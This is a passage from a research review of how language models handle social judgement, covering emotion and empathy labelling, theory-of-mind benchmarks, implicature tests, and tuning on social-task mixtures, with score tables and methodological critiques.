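| Emotion | 16.7 | 28.1 | 49.7 |
| Implicit hate | 16.7 | 17.6 | 28.0 |
| Politeness | 33.3 | 22.6 | 27.0 |
| Empathy | 33.3 | 16.9 | 30.7 |

Training raised all four scores, but the model ended up above chance only on emotion and hate. Its empathy score rose by 14 points, with every answer valid throughout, but the gain is not evidence of better judgement. A program that gave every reply the same label would score 16.7 on empathy. The untuned model was apparently doing nearly that, and training mainly got it to vary its answers. This was reinforcement learning on a very small model, so the result may not hold for instruction tuning.

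### Why empathy stayed at chance

Over three years, the best score on implicit hate rose from 32 to 60, but strangely, scores on empathy did not improve. Weak and strong language models did about equally badly on it, with all 19 scoring between 20 and 32.

Mismatched definitions could explain this. If a model treats "exploration" as a general measure of warmth, becoming better at recognising warmth won't improve its score. Ibrahim and Zaki's results for Jev, a commercial model that returns a label with a probability instead of text, support this reading. On most tasks, Jev's confident answers were usually right, with a median accuracy of about 82% when its confidence was at least 0.9. On empathy, its accuracy at that level of confidence was only 38%, against a base rate of 37%. If Jev had found the exchanges hard to interpret, its confidence should have been low. High confidence in wrong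 answers is what one would expect if it were applying a slightly different definition.

But the explanation isn't entirely satisfying. Whether a reply asks a specific question, a general one or none at all is hardly subtle, and it is odd that a model able to sort hateful posts into six expert categories can't tell. A fault in the prompts or in the released test labels would also produce scores near chance from 19 very different models. Ibrahim and Zaki checked by hand that each answer option corresponded to the right label name, but this would not reveal labels attached to the wrong conversations. Having a few people label 50 of the exchanges from the written definitions would help to settle the question. Until then, the empathy score is weak evidence that language models fail to recognise empathy.

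### Had the Flan models seen these datasets?

Emotion is the only one of the four tasks on which a 2023 model did well and no later model has matched it. Flan-UL2 scored 70.8, nine points above the best 2026 score. Even Flan-T5 with 250 million parameters scored 63.8, higher than every 2026 model in the comparison. GPT-4 scored 50.6.

The Flan mixture probably contained this emotion dataset or a close relative, so the Flan models had learned its conventions in much the same way as the classifier. This is more plausible than so small a model understanding feelings better than Claude Opus 5. The scores across model sizes also support this explanation. From the smallest Flan model to the largest, the emotion scores were 19.8, 63.8, 69.7, 65.7, 66.2 and 70.8, with nearly all of the improvement between the two smallest models. Politeness scores rose more gradually, from 22.4 to 42.4, 44.7 and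 57.2, before levelling off. The frequent agreement with faulty gold labels also suggests prior exposure, because a model that had never seen those labels would have little reason to match them so often.

Neither Ziems and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues report comparing their test sets with the Flan mixture. Some of SocKET clearly overlaps with it. The mixture included SST-2, whose sentences SocKET reuses, and dozens of tasks on toxic language, which resemble SocKET's 24 tasks on offensiveness. Under FLAN's cluster rule, none of these SocKET tasks would count as unseen, so they are "zero-shot" only in a loose sense.

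If some of Flan-T5's training tasks closely resembled the test, its rise from 0.32 to 0.55 overstates how much tuning helps with a social judgement that is new to the model. GPT-3.5 reached almost the same average, but nobody outside OpenAI can check its training data.

Leaving out the Flan models also changes the pattern that the split between everyday and expert labels was meant to explain. GPT-4 becomes the best 2023 model on emotion, closing 62% of the gap, the same share as on politeness. In 2026 the shares for emotion, politeness and implicit hate are 82%, 81% and 94%, so implicit hate, which has expert labels, is now the closest of the three to its classifier. Unfamiliar definitions may well have held back the 2023 models, but for the strongest current models, only the doubtful empathy test still fits that explanation.

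## Working out beliefs, intentions and implied meaning

A model can often label a request as polite from its wording alone. Wording helps less with questions about what someone believes or means, because the text may mention the wrong answer as prominently as the right one. The ability to work out what others believe, want or feel is called theory of mind.

### A moved ball and an indirect refusal

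The classic test of theory of mind involves a false belief. Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Ann moves the ball to a box. The person taking the test must say where Sally will look for the ball when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that Ann moved the ball. Someone who goes by where the ball really is will say the box. In the true-belief version, Sally watches Ann move the ball, so the right answer is the box.

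Understanding implicature also requires inferring what a person has in mind from their words. When Esther asks Juan, "Can you come to my party on Friday?", and he replies, "I have to work", she understands that he is declining, although he doesn't say so.

### GPT-3 in 2022

Sap and colleagues tested GPT-3 on SocialIQa, a set of questions about everyday situations with three possible answers each. In one item, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children, and the question is what Tracy will want to do next. GPT-3 chose saving for a vacation, which is what Aubrey might do. The right answer is that Tracy will want to show her appreciation. This kind of confusion is consistent with GPT-3's lower scores on questions about people other than the protagonist.

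GPT-3 scored 55% on SocialIQa with 35 solved examples in the prompt, compared with 33% for guessing. People scored more than 30 percentage points higher than GPT-3, and models fine-tuned on SocialIQa scored more than 20 points higher.

The second test, ToMi, uses computer-generated stories like the one about Sally, with distracting details added. GPT-3 scored 90 to 100% on questions about where the object was or had been, but at most 60% on questions about beliefs, where guessing gives 50%. It could follow the events but not keep track of who knew about them, and when asked about beliefs it tended to name the object's latest location.

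The researchers compared the probabilities of the permitted answers and gave GPT-3 solved examples, so answer format can't explain these results. The scores therefore support the idea that GPT-3 had learned little about other people's beliefs from pretraining. PaLM, also without instruction tuning, scored 73% on SocialIQa in the same year, so this limit did not apply equally to every pretrained model.

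Sap and colleagues mention in a footnote that InstructGPT performed similarly to GPT-3 on SocialIQa. This suggests that InstructGPT's training on written replies and human feedback did not help much, but a footnote about one test is weak evidence.

### Theory of mind before and after tuning

Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) provide a better comparison in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They tested PaLM and Flan-PaLM, which have the same size and pretraining, so instruction tuning is the only known difference. The models read seven new stories and judged statements about each story as true or false. Half of the statements were about facts and half were about mental states, often nested ones such as what one character thinks another believes.

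| Correct answers, % | PaLM | Flan-PaLM | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facts | 59.6 | 93.6 | 62.9 | 94.3 | 97.5 |
| Mental states | 59.3 | 84.3 | 52.5 | 88.6 | 90.4 |

Instruction tuning raised the score on questions about mental states by 25 points, closing 80% of the gap between PaLM and people. It raised the score on factual questions about the same stories by 34 points, closing 90% of the gap. So tuning helped a great deal with theory of mind, but somewhat less than with plain comprehension.

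Part of both gains came from removing a bias caused by the order of the answer options. PaLM answered "true" 73% of the time when the question asked whether a statement was "true or false", but 47% of the time when "false" came first. Flan-PaLM gave nearly the same answers either way. Its tuning data also included many questions of a similar form, which ask whether a statement follows from a passage.

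The test has only 70 statements about mental states, each presented under four conditions. The human score is also probably higher than a typical person's, because the researchers counted the majority answer to each statement as the human answer.

The other models show how much is left unexplained. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which is also instruction-tuned, did no better than chance on mental states, so tuning alone is not enough. Street and colleagues suggest that a model needs both sufficient size and tuning. GPT-4 had training with human feedback as well, but it also differs from Flan-PaLM in its size and pretraining, so its slightly higher score cannot reveal what human feedback contributes. (The difference between the two was not statistically significant.)

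Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, found no such benefit from tuning. They tested 41 open base and instruction-tuned models on 192 short passages about a moved object. Each passage stopped just before the location, as in "John looks for the book in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the two containers. Average accuracy was 56.4%. The base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B reached the best score, 74.5%, while people scored 82.7%.

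Only the number of parameters predicted a model's accuracy. A tenfold increase was associated with a gain of about eight points, while instruction tuning made no significant difference.

The form of the task may explain why the two studies disagree. A pretrained model already finishes sentences, and FLAN gained little on most tasks of that kind. Judging whether a statement is true requires the model to treat the prompt as a question. If so, much of Flan-PaLM's gain came from using what PaLM had already learned. But Flan-PaLM is far larger than any of the 41 models, and tuning may help only at that scale. Testing PaLM and Flan-PaLM on unfinished sentences would help to decide between these explanations.

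Even before tuning, performance depends on more than model size. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), the pretrained model Pythia 12B came close to OLMo 2 13B on true beliefs but not on false ones. The two models are nearly the same size, so the difference may come from their pretraining data.

### Research tasks or individually written instructions

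Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, compared how well models understand implicature when tuned on research tasks with reused templates, as FLAN was, and when tuned on individually written instructions. They used 600 exchanges like the one between Esther and Juan, each with an implied yes or no. For each exchange, they checked whether the model gave the text a higher probability when it ended with "which means no" or "which means yes". They averaged the results over six prompt wordings.

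| Accuracy, % | Tuning | Zero-shot | Five examples |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3, 175B | None | 57.7 | 68.7 |
| Cohere base, 52B | None | 58.5 | 65.1 |
| BlenderBot, 2.7B | Conversations | 53.4 | 53.3 |
| T0, 11B | Research tasks | 55.6 | 47.0 |
| Flan-T5, 11B | Research tasks | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| Cohere command, 52B | Individual instructions | 60.2 | 75.4 |
| text-davinci-001 | Individual instructions | 72.3 | 74.5 |
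| text-davinci-002 | Individual instructions | 70.6 | 79.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | The same, plus human feedback | 71.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4 | The same, plus human feedback | 81.8 | 82.0 |

On a test of implied meaning, people averaged 86.2%. Models tuned on research tasks did about as well as untuned models, while most models tuned on individual instructions did much better. Ruis and colleagues conclude that tuning on individual instructions is important for understanding implied meaning, perhaps because the data are more varied.

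The two groups also differ in size and pretraining, which seriously weakens the comparison. T0 and Flan-T5 have 11 billion weights, and Cohere command has 52 billion. Within OpenAI's 001 series, zero-shot accuracy rose with size from 56.5% to 72.3%, and the smallest model scored below Flan-T5 even though it was tuned on individually written instructions. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge they can't be certain of the cause, because the companies kept their training methods secret. A proper test would tune copies of one base model on each kind of data.

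The two Cohere models come closest to a controlled comparison, since the company made one by tuning the other. Tuning added only 1.7 points zero-shot, well within the variation between prompts, but 10.3 points with five examples. Ruis and colleagues think that the tuned model understood the exchanges but was poorly calibrated between "yes" and "no" until it saw an example. Its accuracy did not fall when they gave it examples with random labels, which supports this explanation. This is therefore some evidence that tuning on individual instructions helps with implicature, but hardly any that it helps zero-shot.

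Preference training seems to have made little difference. text-davinci-003, which added human feedback, scored within a point of text-davinci-002 in both settings. GPT-4 did better, but it differs in too many other ways to attribute the improvement to human feedback. The researchers also had to score its written answers because they couldn't obtain its probabilities.

BlenderBot did poorly even though it was trained on conversations, which have been suggested as a way to teach models what static text leaves out. This training evidently wasn't enough for a model of this size, though a larger one might have learned more from it.

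Implicatures also vary in how much social knowledge they require. If someone asks "Do you know all these people?" and you say "Some", the answer almost always means "not all". But "I've gotta get up early" means "no" only in reply to something like an invitation to stay for a drink. Both people and models were usually less accurate on such context-dependent replies. GPT-4 outperformed Cohere command mostly on replies with a fixed meaning, and the two were about equally accurate on the context-dependent ones.

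Writing out the reasoning brought GPT-4 to 86.5% with five worked examples, level with the human average. It had previously got wrong an exchange in which someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it", which implies that there is one. However, every prompt told GPT-4 to answer yes or no, while in real conversation a model also has to notice that someone is implying something.

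### Passing the classic tests, failing altered ones

By 2023 and 2024, the strongest models could pass the standard tests. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-4 solved about as many of forty newly written false-belief tasks as six-year-old children do. In another comparison from 2024, GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs and better than them on irony and other non-literal language.

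Small changes to the stories could still cause failures. In one classic test, a person finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many original tests but failed the altered versions, which suggests that it had learned how such stories usually end. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) conclude that later models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many standard tests but remain sensitive to changes like these. They also conclude that models do worse than people when beliefs emerge over a conversation.

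Models also did worse when they had to choose an action based on what someone believes. *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (2023) turned ToMi's questions about beliefs into choices between actions. GPT-4 scored 93% on the original questions and 50% on the new ones, while people scored 100% and 90%. Guessing would score 50% and 26%, so GPT-4 got 86% of the way from guessing to human performance on the original questions, but only 38% on the new ones.

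### Knowing a belief without using it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests inferring what a person knows, predicting what they will do and judging what they did separately, with three questions about the same two-sentence story. In one story, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary knows about the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mold, and, once she has paid, whether that was reasonable. The benchmark has 1,147 stories, and each question has two possible answers.

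| Correct answers, % | Awareness | Next action | Judgement of the action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Most of these models almost always recognised that Mary doesn't know about the mold, yet many then expected her to report it. Scores far below 50% on the last question mean that the models consistently condemned what she did, apparently because they judged her by what the reader knows. Gu and colleagues kept only stories that all three annotators accepted in every respect, so disagreement between annotators doesn't explain the errors.

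A high awareness score doesn't by itself show that a model understands beliefs, because the main character is unaware in every story and a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights scored 91.8%, while the 3-billion version scored 62.1%. This pattern looks more like a tendency to answer "no" than an understanding of beliefs. Adding matching stories in which the character does know, as in the transparent-bag test, would distinguish the two.

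Reminding a model of its answer about awareness helped, but unevenly. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67.0% to 96.9% on actions and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgements. With the same reminder, Llama 3.1 405B reached 89.5% on actions but only 25.8% on judgements. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step raised its score on actions from 49.5% to 62.8%. In one of its remaining errors, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep away from the snake, but did not address how the neighbour could know about it.

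In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) asked whether models that recognise a belief but don't apply it lack the ability or fail to use it. On SimpleToM, Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on questions about awareness and 28.9% on questions about actions. A reminder raised the action score to 63.2%, and briefly training the model on a related question with its answer brought it to 69.7%. Much of the weakness was therefore in using a belief the model had recognised, as the elicitation hypothesis predicts.

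A solved example in the prompt raised Llama's score on actions to 66.0% but lowered its score on judgements from 26.2% to 14.0%. The gap between recognising a belief and using it also depends on the test. On another benchmark, OpenToM, the gap was at most 8.5 points for the three models in the study.

Gu and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B scored 88.1% on awareness, 38.5% on actions and 54.6% on judgements in SimpleToM. These scores are quite different from those of Saxena and colleagues, who compared the probabilities of the possible answers, so differences in scoring or prompts may explain the discrepancy. Neither study compares a base model with its tuned version, so they show what tuned models still get wrong, but not whether tuning narrowed or widened the gap.

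The newest model in the SimpleToM table dates from 2025, and some models from that year could act on beliefs well. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan and act to give someone else a particular belief. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points higher than people, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 21 points lower. GPT-5's mediocre SimpleToM scores therefore don't reflect a general inability to use beliefs.

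Smaller models seem to have more trouble. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) tested 11 open models that process images and text, none with more than 15 billion weights. The models played a game in a virtual room, where one character knew which of two boxes held a reward and had to guide or mislead another through movement, gaze, facial expression and speech. They mostly failed to produce consistent signals or to respond to them.

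### Does longer reasoning help?

On SimpleToM, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long reasoning before they answer, had the highest average scores. But o1, another reasoning model, scored 58.8% on actions, lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored without such reasoning. Raising o1's reasoning effort added only about one point.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three other tests. HiToM has deeply nested beliefs and characters who deceive one another, ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. Each cell gives the accuracy without and then with extended reasoning:

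| Accuracy, % | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| GPT-4o, o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |

Reasoning raised scores for every pair on ToMBench, lowered them for every pair on ToMATO and had mixed effects on HiToM. The Qwen rows are the cleanest comparisons because each uses a single set of weights with reasoning switched on or off. They measure the effect of writing out reasoning, but not of the training that taught the model to do it. The models in the other two rows also differ in training, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning training on theory of mind.

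Gong and colleagues argue that long reasoning can lower performance on hard problems. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% when made to stop reasoning after 1,500 tokens and answer, which was higher than its score with unrestricted reasoning or with none.

A simpler explanation for some of these failures may be that DeepSeek-R1 ran out of tokens before it finished answering. The researchers limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever the settings allowed it, and the model's errors on HiToM peaked at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English. If answers were being cut off, forcing a model to answer earlier would help by letting it finish. Repeating the test with a much higher limit would show whether long reasoning itself does any harm.

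Reasoning models also improved markedly when the researchers removed HiToM's answer options. The models' written reasoning suggested that they had been looking for the most plausible option instead of tracking who believed what.

### Safety training and the attribution of minds

Chat models also learn to avoid claiming feelings or consciousness. If that training discouraged them from reasoning about minds in general, it could weaken their theory of mind. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) compared three small instruction-tuned models with versions of the same models that lacked the effects of safety training.

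Safety training made the models attribute less of a mind to themselves, chatbots, robots and animals. The safety-trained models rated animals' minds lower than people did. Their scores on three theory-of-mind tests, including SimpleToM, did not differ significantly from those of the other versions. A comparison of the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B was consistent with this. After tuning, the model's internal representation of attributing minds was more strongly opposed to its representation of safety, but the relation between safety and theory of mind had hardly changed.

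This evidence concerns safety training, not instruction tuning or preference training as a whole. The study tested only three models of at most 9 billion weights, so it could have missed a small effect. The largest difference was on HiToM, where the versions without the effects of safety training scored about four points lower, just short of statistical significance. If safety training weakened theory of mind, one would expect those versions to score higher.

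## Tuning on social tasks

If models gain less on social tasks because their task mixtures contain few of them, tuning on a mixture of social tasks should remove the shortfall and also help with social tasks outside the mixture. Several teams have tuned models this way, some on labelling tasks such as sentiment and offensiveness, others on stories about what people believe. Scores on the trained tasks usually rise a great deal, but results on other tasks are much less consistent.

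### One model for twenty social tasks

Dey and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on 20 social datasets and called the result Socialite-Llama. The datasets cover all five of SocKET's task groups. The researchers wrote an instruction for each dataset by hand, usually with a list of permitted labels, and converted ratings into classes. For example, a joke rated above 3 became "high humor".

Four of the tasks came from a single large dataset on offensive language. When the researchers used all 35,000 of its examples for each task, the model did worse on politeness and on judging whether two texts take the same side in an argument. They therefore limited the largest datasets to 8,000 examples per task, similar to FLAN's cap, which left about 108,000 examples in all. Using LoRA, they trained only 4.1 million added weights. Training took about 21 hours on two GPUs, which would cost around $34 to rent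 for that time.

Socialite-Llama beat Llama 2 on all 20 trained tasks, both zero-shot and few-shot. Llama 2's zero-shot scores were often too low to be explained by wrong judgements alone, which makes the gains look enormous. On a test with four types of figurative language, Llama 2 had a macro F1 of 4.8, while a program that always gave the same label would score 10 if the classes were of equal size. Most of Llama 2's outputs were probably not valid labels, so the gain likely came largely from producing valid labels more often.

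Llama 2's few-shot scores are a better baseline, because solved examples show the model what an answer looks like. These are plain averages of the macro F1 scores that Dey and colleagues report:

| Average macro F1 | Llama 2, zero-shot | Llama 2, few-shot | Socialite-Llama, zero-shot | Socialite-Llama, few-shot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 trained tasks | 21.9 | 51.5 | 74.1 | 68.5 |
| 6 related tasks | 23.7 | 52.9 | 50.9 | 54.9 |

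(The few-shot prompts contained 15 examples, except that Socialite-Llama had five on the trained tasks.)

On the trained tasks, Socialite-Llama without examples scored about 23 points higher than Llama 2 with examples, so tuning taught it more than the answer format. One of these tasks is the empathy test, which asks how far a reply explores someone's situation. Zero-shot models have stayed near chance on it since 2023. The instruction defined "exploration", yet Llama 2 scored only 29.4 with 15 examples. Socialite-Llama scored 57.0 after training on about 2,200 labelled examples. A definition and a few examples were evidently not enough for Llama 2, though a stronger model might make better use of them.

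Socialite-Llama matched or beat a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier on 10 of the 14 tasks that both were trained on. Its largest lead was 88 to 76, on judging whether two texts take the same side. That test set has only 17 pairs, so the lead amounts to about two answers. The politeness test set is also small, with 32 items.

### The six related tasks

The other six tasks are a better test of whether the model learned something general about social language:

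| Macro F1 | Llama 2, zero-shot | Llama 2, 15 examples | Socialite-Llama, zero-shot | Socialite-Llama, 15 examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate speech | 31.3 | 68.7 | 39.6 | 42.1 |
| Irony | 32.2 | 47.1 | 59.0 | 43.0 |
| Politeness of Wikipedia requests and similar texts | 1.2 | 58.6 | 64.9 | 63.2 |
| Optimism | 44.5 | 56.6 | 37.0 | 62.2 |
| Complaints | 22.8 | 58.2 | 85.4 | 79.4 |
| Agreement between two texts | 10.0 | 28.1 | 19.3 | 39.5 |

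Dey and colleagues count an improvement from tuning on five of the six tasks. This is correct if we use the better of each model's zero-shot and 15-example scores, with hate speech as the exception. It is also correct for the zero-shot scores alone, with optimism as the exception. With 15 examples for both models, tuning helped on four tasks and hurt on hate speech and irony.

The sizes of the gains vary even more. The zero-shot politeness score rose by almost 64 points, but Llama 2 had scored only 1.2, which is possible only if nearly all its answers were invalid or wrong for both classes. Always answering "polite" would score about 33 if the classes were equal in size. With examples, Llama 2 scored 58.6, only about six points below Socialite-Llama's zero-shot score. The complaint task gives the best evidence for transfer, because Socialite-Llama did much better on it than Llama 2 did with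 or without examples.

The drop on optimism may come from the training labels. In one training task, Socialite-Llama sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness, so it may have learned to use "optimism" for one emotion among several. In the new task, it labels a text as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. With 15 examples of the new task, its score rose from 37.0 to 62.2.

The hate speech result is harder to explain. Few-shot examples raised Llama 2's score by 37 points but Socialite-Llama's by less than three. Perhaps Socialite-Llama had learned a broad idea of offence from four tasks on offensive language, while this dataset counts only hatred of women or immigrants. Llama 2's two macro F1 scores, 31.34 and 68.66, also add up to exactly 100, which would be a strange coincidence and may indicate a mistake in the table. Excluding hate speech, Socialite-Llama leads few-shot Llama 2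 by an average of about three points when zero-shot and eight points when few-shot.

A small experiment with the hate speech prompt suggests that some of what the model learned was tied to particular instructions. The researchers replaced the new instruction with instructions from four similar tasks the model had been trained on. The instructions for detecting offensiveness and intent to offend improved the zero-shot score, while those for sexism and group prejudice lowered it.

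Dey and colleagues warn that the related tasks resemble the trained ones. The training mixture included another politeness dataset, a task on taking the same side in an argument, and sarcasm as a type of figurative language, so FLAN's rule would not count several of the six related tasks as unseen. The study also didn't include a model tuned on the same number of non-social examples. Practice with any classification tasks might have produced much of the zero-shot gain, since it would also teach Llama 2 to give a valid label. Socialite-Llama is more useful than Llama 2 for someone with no labelled examples, but the comparison doesn't show that the social content of the mixture caused the improvement.

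### Which social tasks share information

Choi and colleagues looked more directly at how social tasks are related. They fine-tuned a model on one SocKET task, ran it on the test set of another, and measured the correlation between its predictions and the correct labels. They did this for 55 tasks, which gave a 55 × 55 matrix of correlations.

Tasks on offensiveness correlated strongly with one another, as did those on sentiment and emotion, and those in the group that includes politeness and empathy. There were few strong correlations among tasks on humour or trustworthiness. Some tasks in different groups were also correlated, such as those on politeness and hate speech. Models trained on general toxicity data predicted abuse aimed at a person better than a model trained to predict such abuse did.

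The map shows that the tasks share information, but not that a model trained on one could perform another. Choi and colleagues used absolute correlations, so a model that got every answer backwards would count as a perfect match. A politeness classifier may predict offensiveness in this sense because its "polite" scores fall as offensiveness rises. The shared information could also be as simple as which words are insults.

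They then tested whether training on many social tasks improves performance on each of them. They first trained the model on all tasks in a group, or on all of SocKET, and then on the single task being tested. They compared this model with one trained only on that task.

| Average score | Single task | Same group first | All tasks first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trustworthiness | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
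| Humour and sarcasm | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Sentiment and emotion | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Politeness, empathy, intimacy, complaints | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Offensiveness | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The extra training did not raise any group's average. It significantly lowered trustworthiness scores in both cases, and humour scores when the model trained on all tasks. These two groups have the weakest links on the map, which suggests that unrelated social tasks can interfere with each other. Some individual tasks did improve, especially in the offensiveness group.

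### Why the two studies disagree

The studies measure different things. In SocKET's experiment, the model always had the full training set for the task under test, often thousands of examples, so training on other tasks could add little. Socialite-Llama had no training examples from its six related tasks, which left more room for improvement. Its zero-shot baseline also often failed to give a valid label, while SocKET's baseline was a working classifier that could only give valid labels.

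The two models also receive tasks differently. SocKET's model processes text with one shared component and a separate output layer for each task, with no instructions, so it cannot learn from wording that "impolite" in one dataset is similar to "offensive" in another. Socialite-Llama's instructions contain both words and it answers in words, so it can use what it learned about their meanings in pretraining. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that training on many tasks without instructions did not improve FLAN's average performance on unseen tasks.

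Model size and the choice of data may matter too. Socialite-Llama has 7 billion weights and was trained on 20 selected tasks, with a cap on the largest. SocKET's full mixture has 58 tasks of very uneven size, which could be harder for a much smaller model to learn. Still, the studies agree that adding more social data can hurt performance on other social tasks. Dey and colleagues saw this in their instruction-tuned model, which did worse on politeness when offensive-language data dominated the mixture.

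Neither result refutes the other. The studies also don't properly test the shortage explanation, because neither compares a social mixture with an ordinary one of the same size.

### Spelling out what speakers leave unsaid

Another approach is to put the missing social information into the prompt. Sap and colleagues had argued that text usually leaves out why people say things and how listeners react. *Social Scaffolds* (Dutt, Rosé and Sap, 2025) used several language models to write about 200,000 short explanations, known as rationales, each describing the speaker's intention, the listener's reaction or something the speaker takes for granted. The main experiments used the rationales that GPT-4o wrote.

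In one conversation, a buyer offers $150 for a bicycle, and the seller replies that it is in good condition and has custom paint. The rationale for the seller's intention is that they want to justify the price. In reaction, the buyer understands but still has a limited budget. The unstated assumption is that good condition and unusual features justify a higher price.

The researchers used six tasks: strategies for persuading people to donate, negotiating over camping supplies, resisting persuasion while bargaining, types of argument, aspects of empathy, and types of implicit hate. Because the datasets have different labels, they turned every item into a yes-or-no question about whether a remark fits the definition of a label. For each task, they trained a small Flan-T5 on it and tested the model on the other five, which gave 30 pairs of training and test tasks.

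Training with all three kinds of rationale significantly improved performance on the new task in 44% of cases, compared with the same training without rationales. Intentions alone did so in about 31%. Their average effect was positive for 28 of the 30 pairs, so the benefit was common but often small. Rationales helped most on datasets with rare labels.

These tests involve transfer between less similar tasks than most of Socialite-Llama's, because detecting a bargaining tactic has little to do with recognising a racist stereotype. But the gain measures the value of the rationales, not of training on a social task. GPT-4o also wrote rationales for the test items, so part of the social judgement came from a much stronger model. Dutt and colleagues found that performance fell when they removed the original remark and kept only the rationale, so the small model was still using the conversation.

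Rationales also helped without training. Adding intentions to a zero-shot prompt raised the score of Gemma-2-9B, an instruction-tuned Google model, from 33.9 to 38.8 on implicit hate and from 48.8 to 55.0 on empathy. Llama-3-8B gained less than half a point on each. Gemma's improvement without extra tuning suggests that at least part of its difficulty was working out the unstated meaning rather than knowing the labels.

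Flan-T5's original training mixture already included several tasks on detecting negotiation strategies, so one or two of the six tasks may not have been new to it. The comparison between training with and without rationales is still fair, because both versions started from the same model.

### Training on stories about beliefs

Theory-of-mind tests are easier to turn into training data because a program can generate the stories and work out the answers. The questions are often about nested beliefs. A first-order question might be "Where does Oliver think the tangerine is?", and a second-order question might be "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks the tangerine is?" A fourth-order question involves a chain of four people's beliefs.

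In a project called ToM-RL, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 theory-of-mind questions, which they describe in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* Of these, 2,000 followed the format of the HiToM test and went up to the third order. The other 1,200 came from ExploreToM, a set of stories that a search program makes deliberately difficult. They trained one copy of each model by reinforcement learning, with rewards for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, and another by supervised tuning on the answers alone.

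| Accuracy, % | Before | Reinforcement learning | Supervised tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 billion weights, fourth-order questions | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| 0.5 billion weights, ToMi | 29.4 | 54.3 | 77.8 |
| 7 billion weights, fourth-order questions | 28.8 | 82.8 | 94.0 |
| 7 billion weights, ToMi | 54.7 | 74.0 | 80.9 |
| 7 billion weights, ExploreToM retold as natural stories | 45.4 | 74.8 | 78.0 |

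The training data contained no fourth-order questions or ToMi stories, so both kinds of training helped with new material. But ToMi uses the same kind of plot as the training stories, in which people enter rooms, move objects and leave. It also seems unlikely that a model with half a billion parameters learned to track four levels of nested beliefs, since GPT-4o answered only 46% of the fourth-order questions correctly.

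The models' written reasoning gives more grounds for doubt. After reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers were 88% shorter, while its accuracy on HiToM almost doubled. Smaller models often just repeated the answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to solve such tests by using regularities in how programs generate the stories, without following anyone's beliefs.

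One larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version built for long inputs, did seem to learn reasoning that another model could use. When the researchers gave its reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 91.8%. Accuracy still reached 77.3% when they removed the final sentence, which often contained the answer. Earlier sentences could also have given the answer away, but the result suggests that the larger model's reasoning contained useful steps.

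Supervised tuning reduced scores on school mathematics problems to nearly zero, while reinforcement learning left them unchanged. Training on short answers about tangerines and containers may have taught the model to stop working through problems. Mixing in other tasks might prevent this, but the researchers did not test it.

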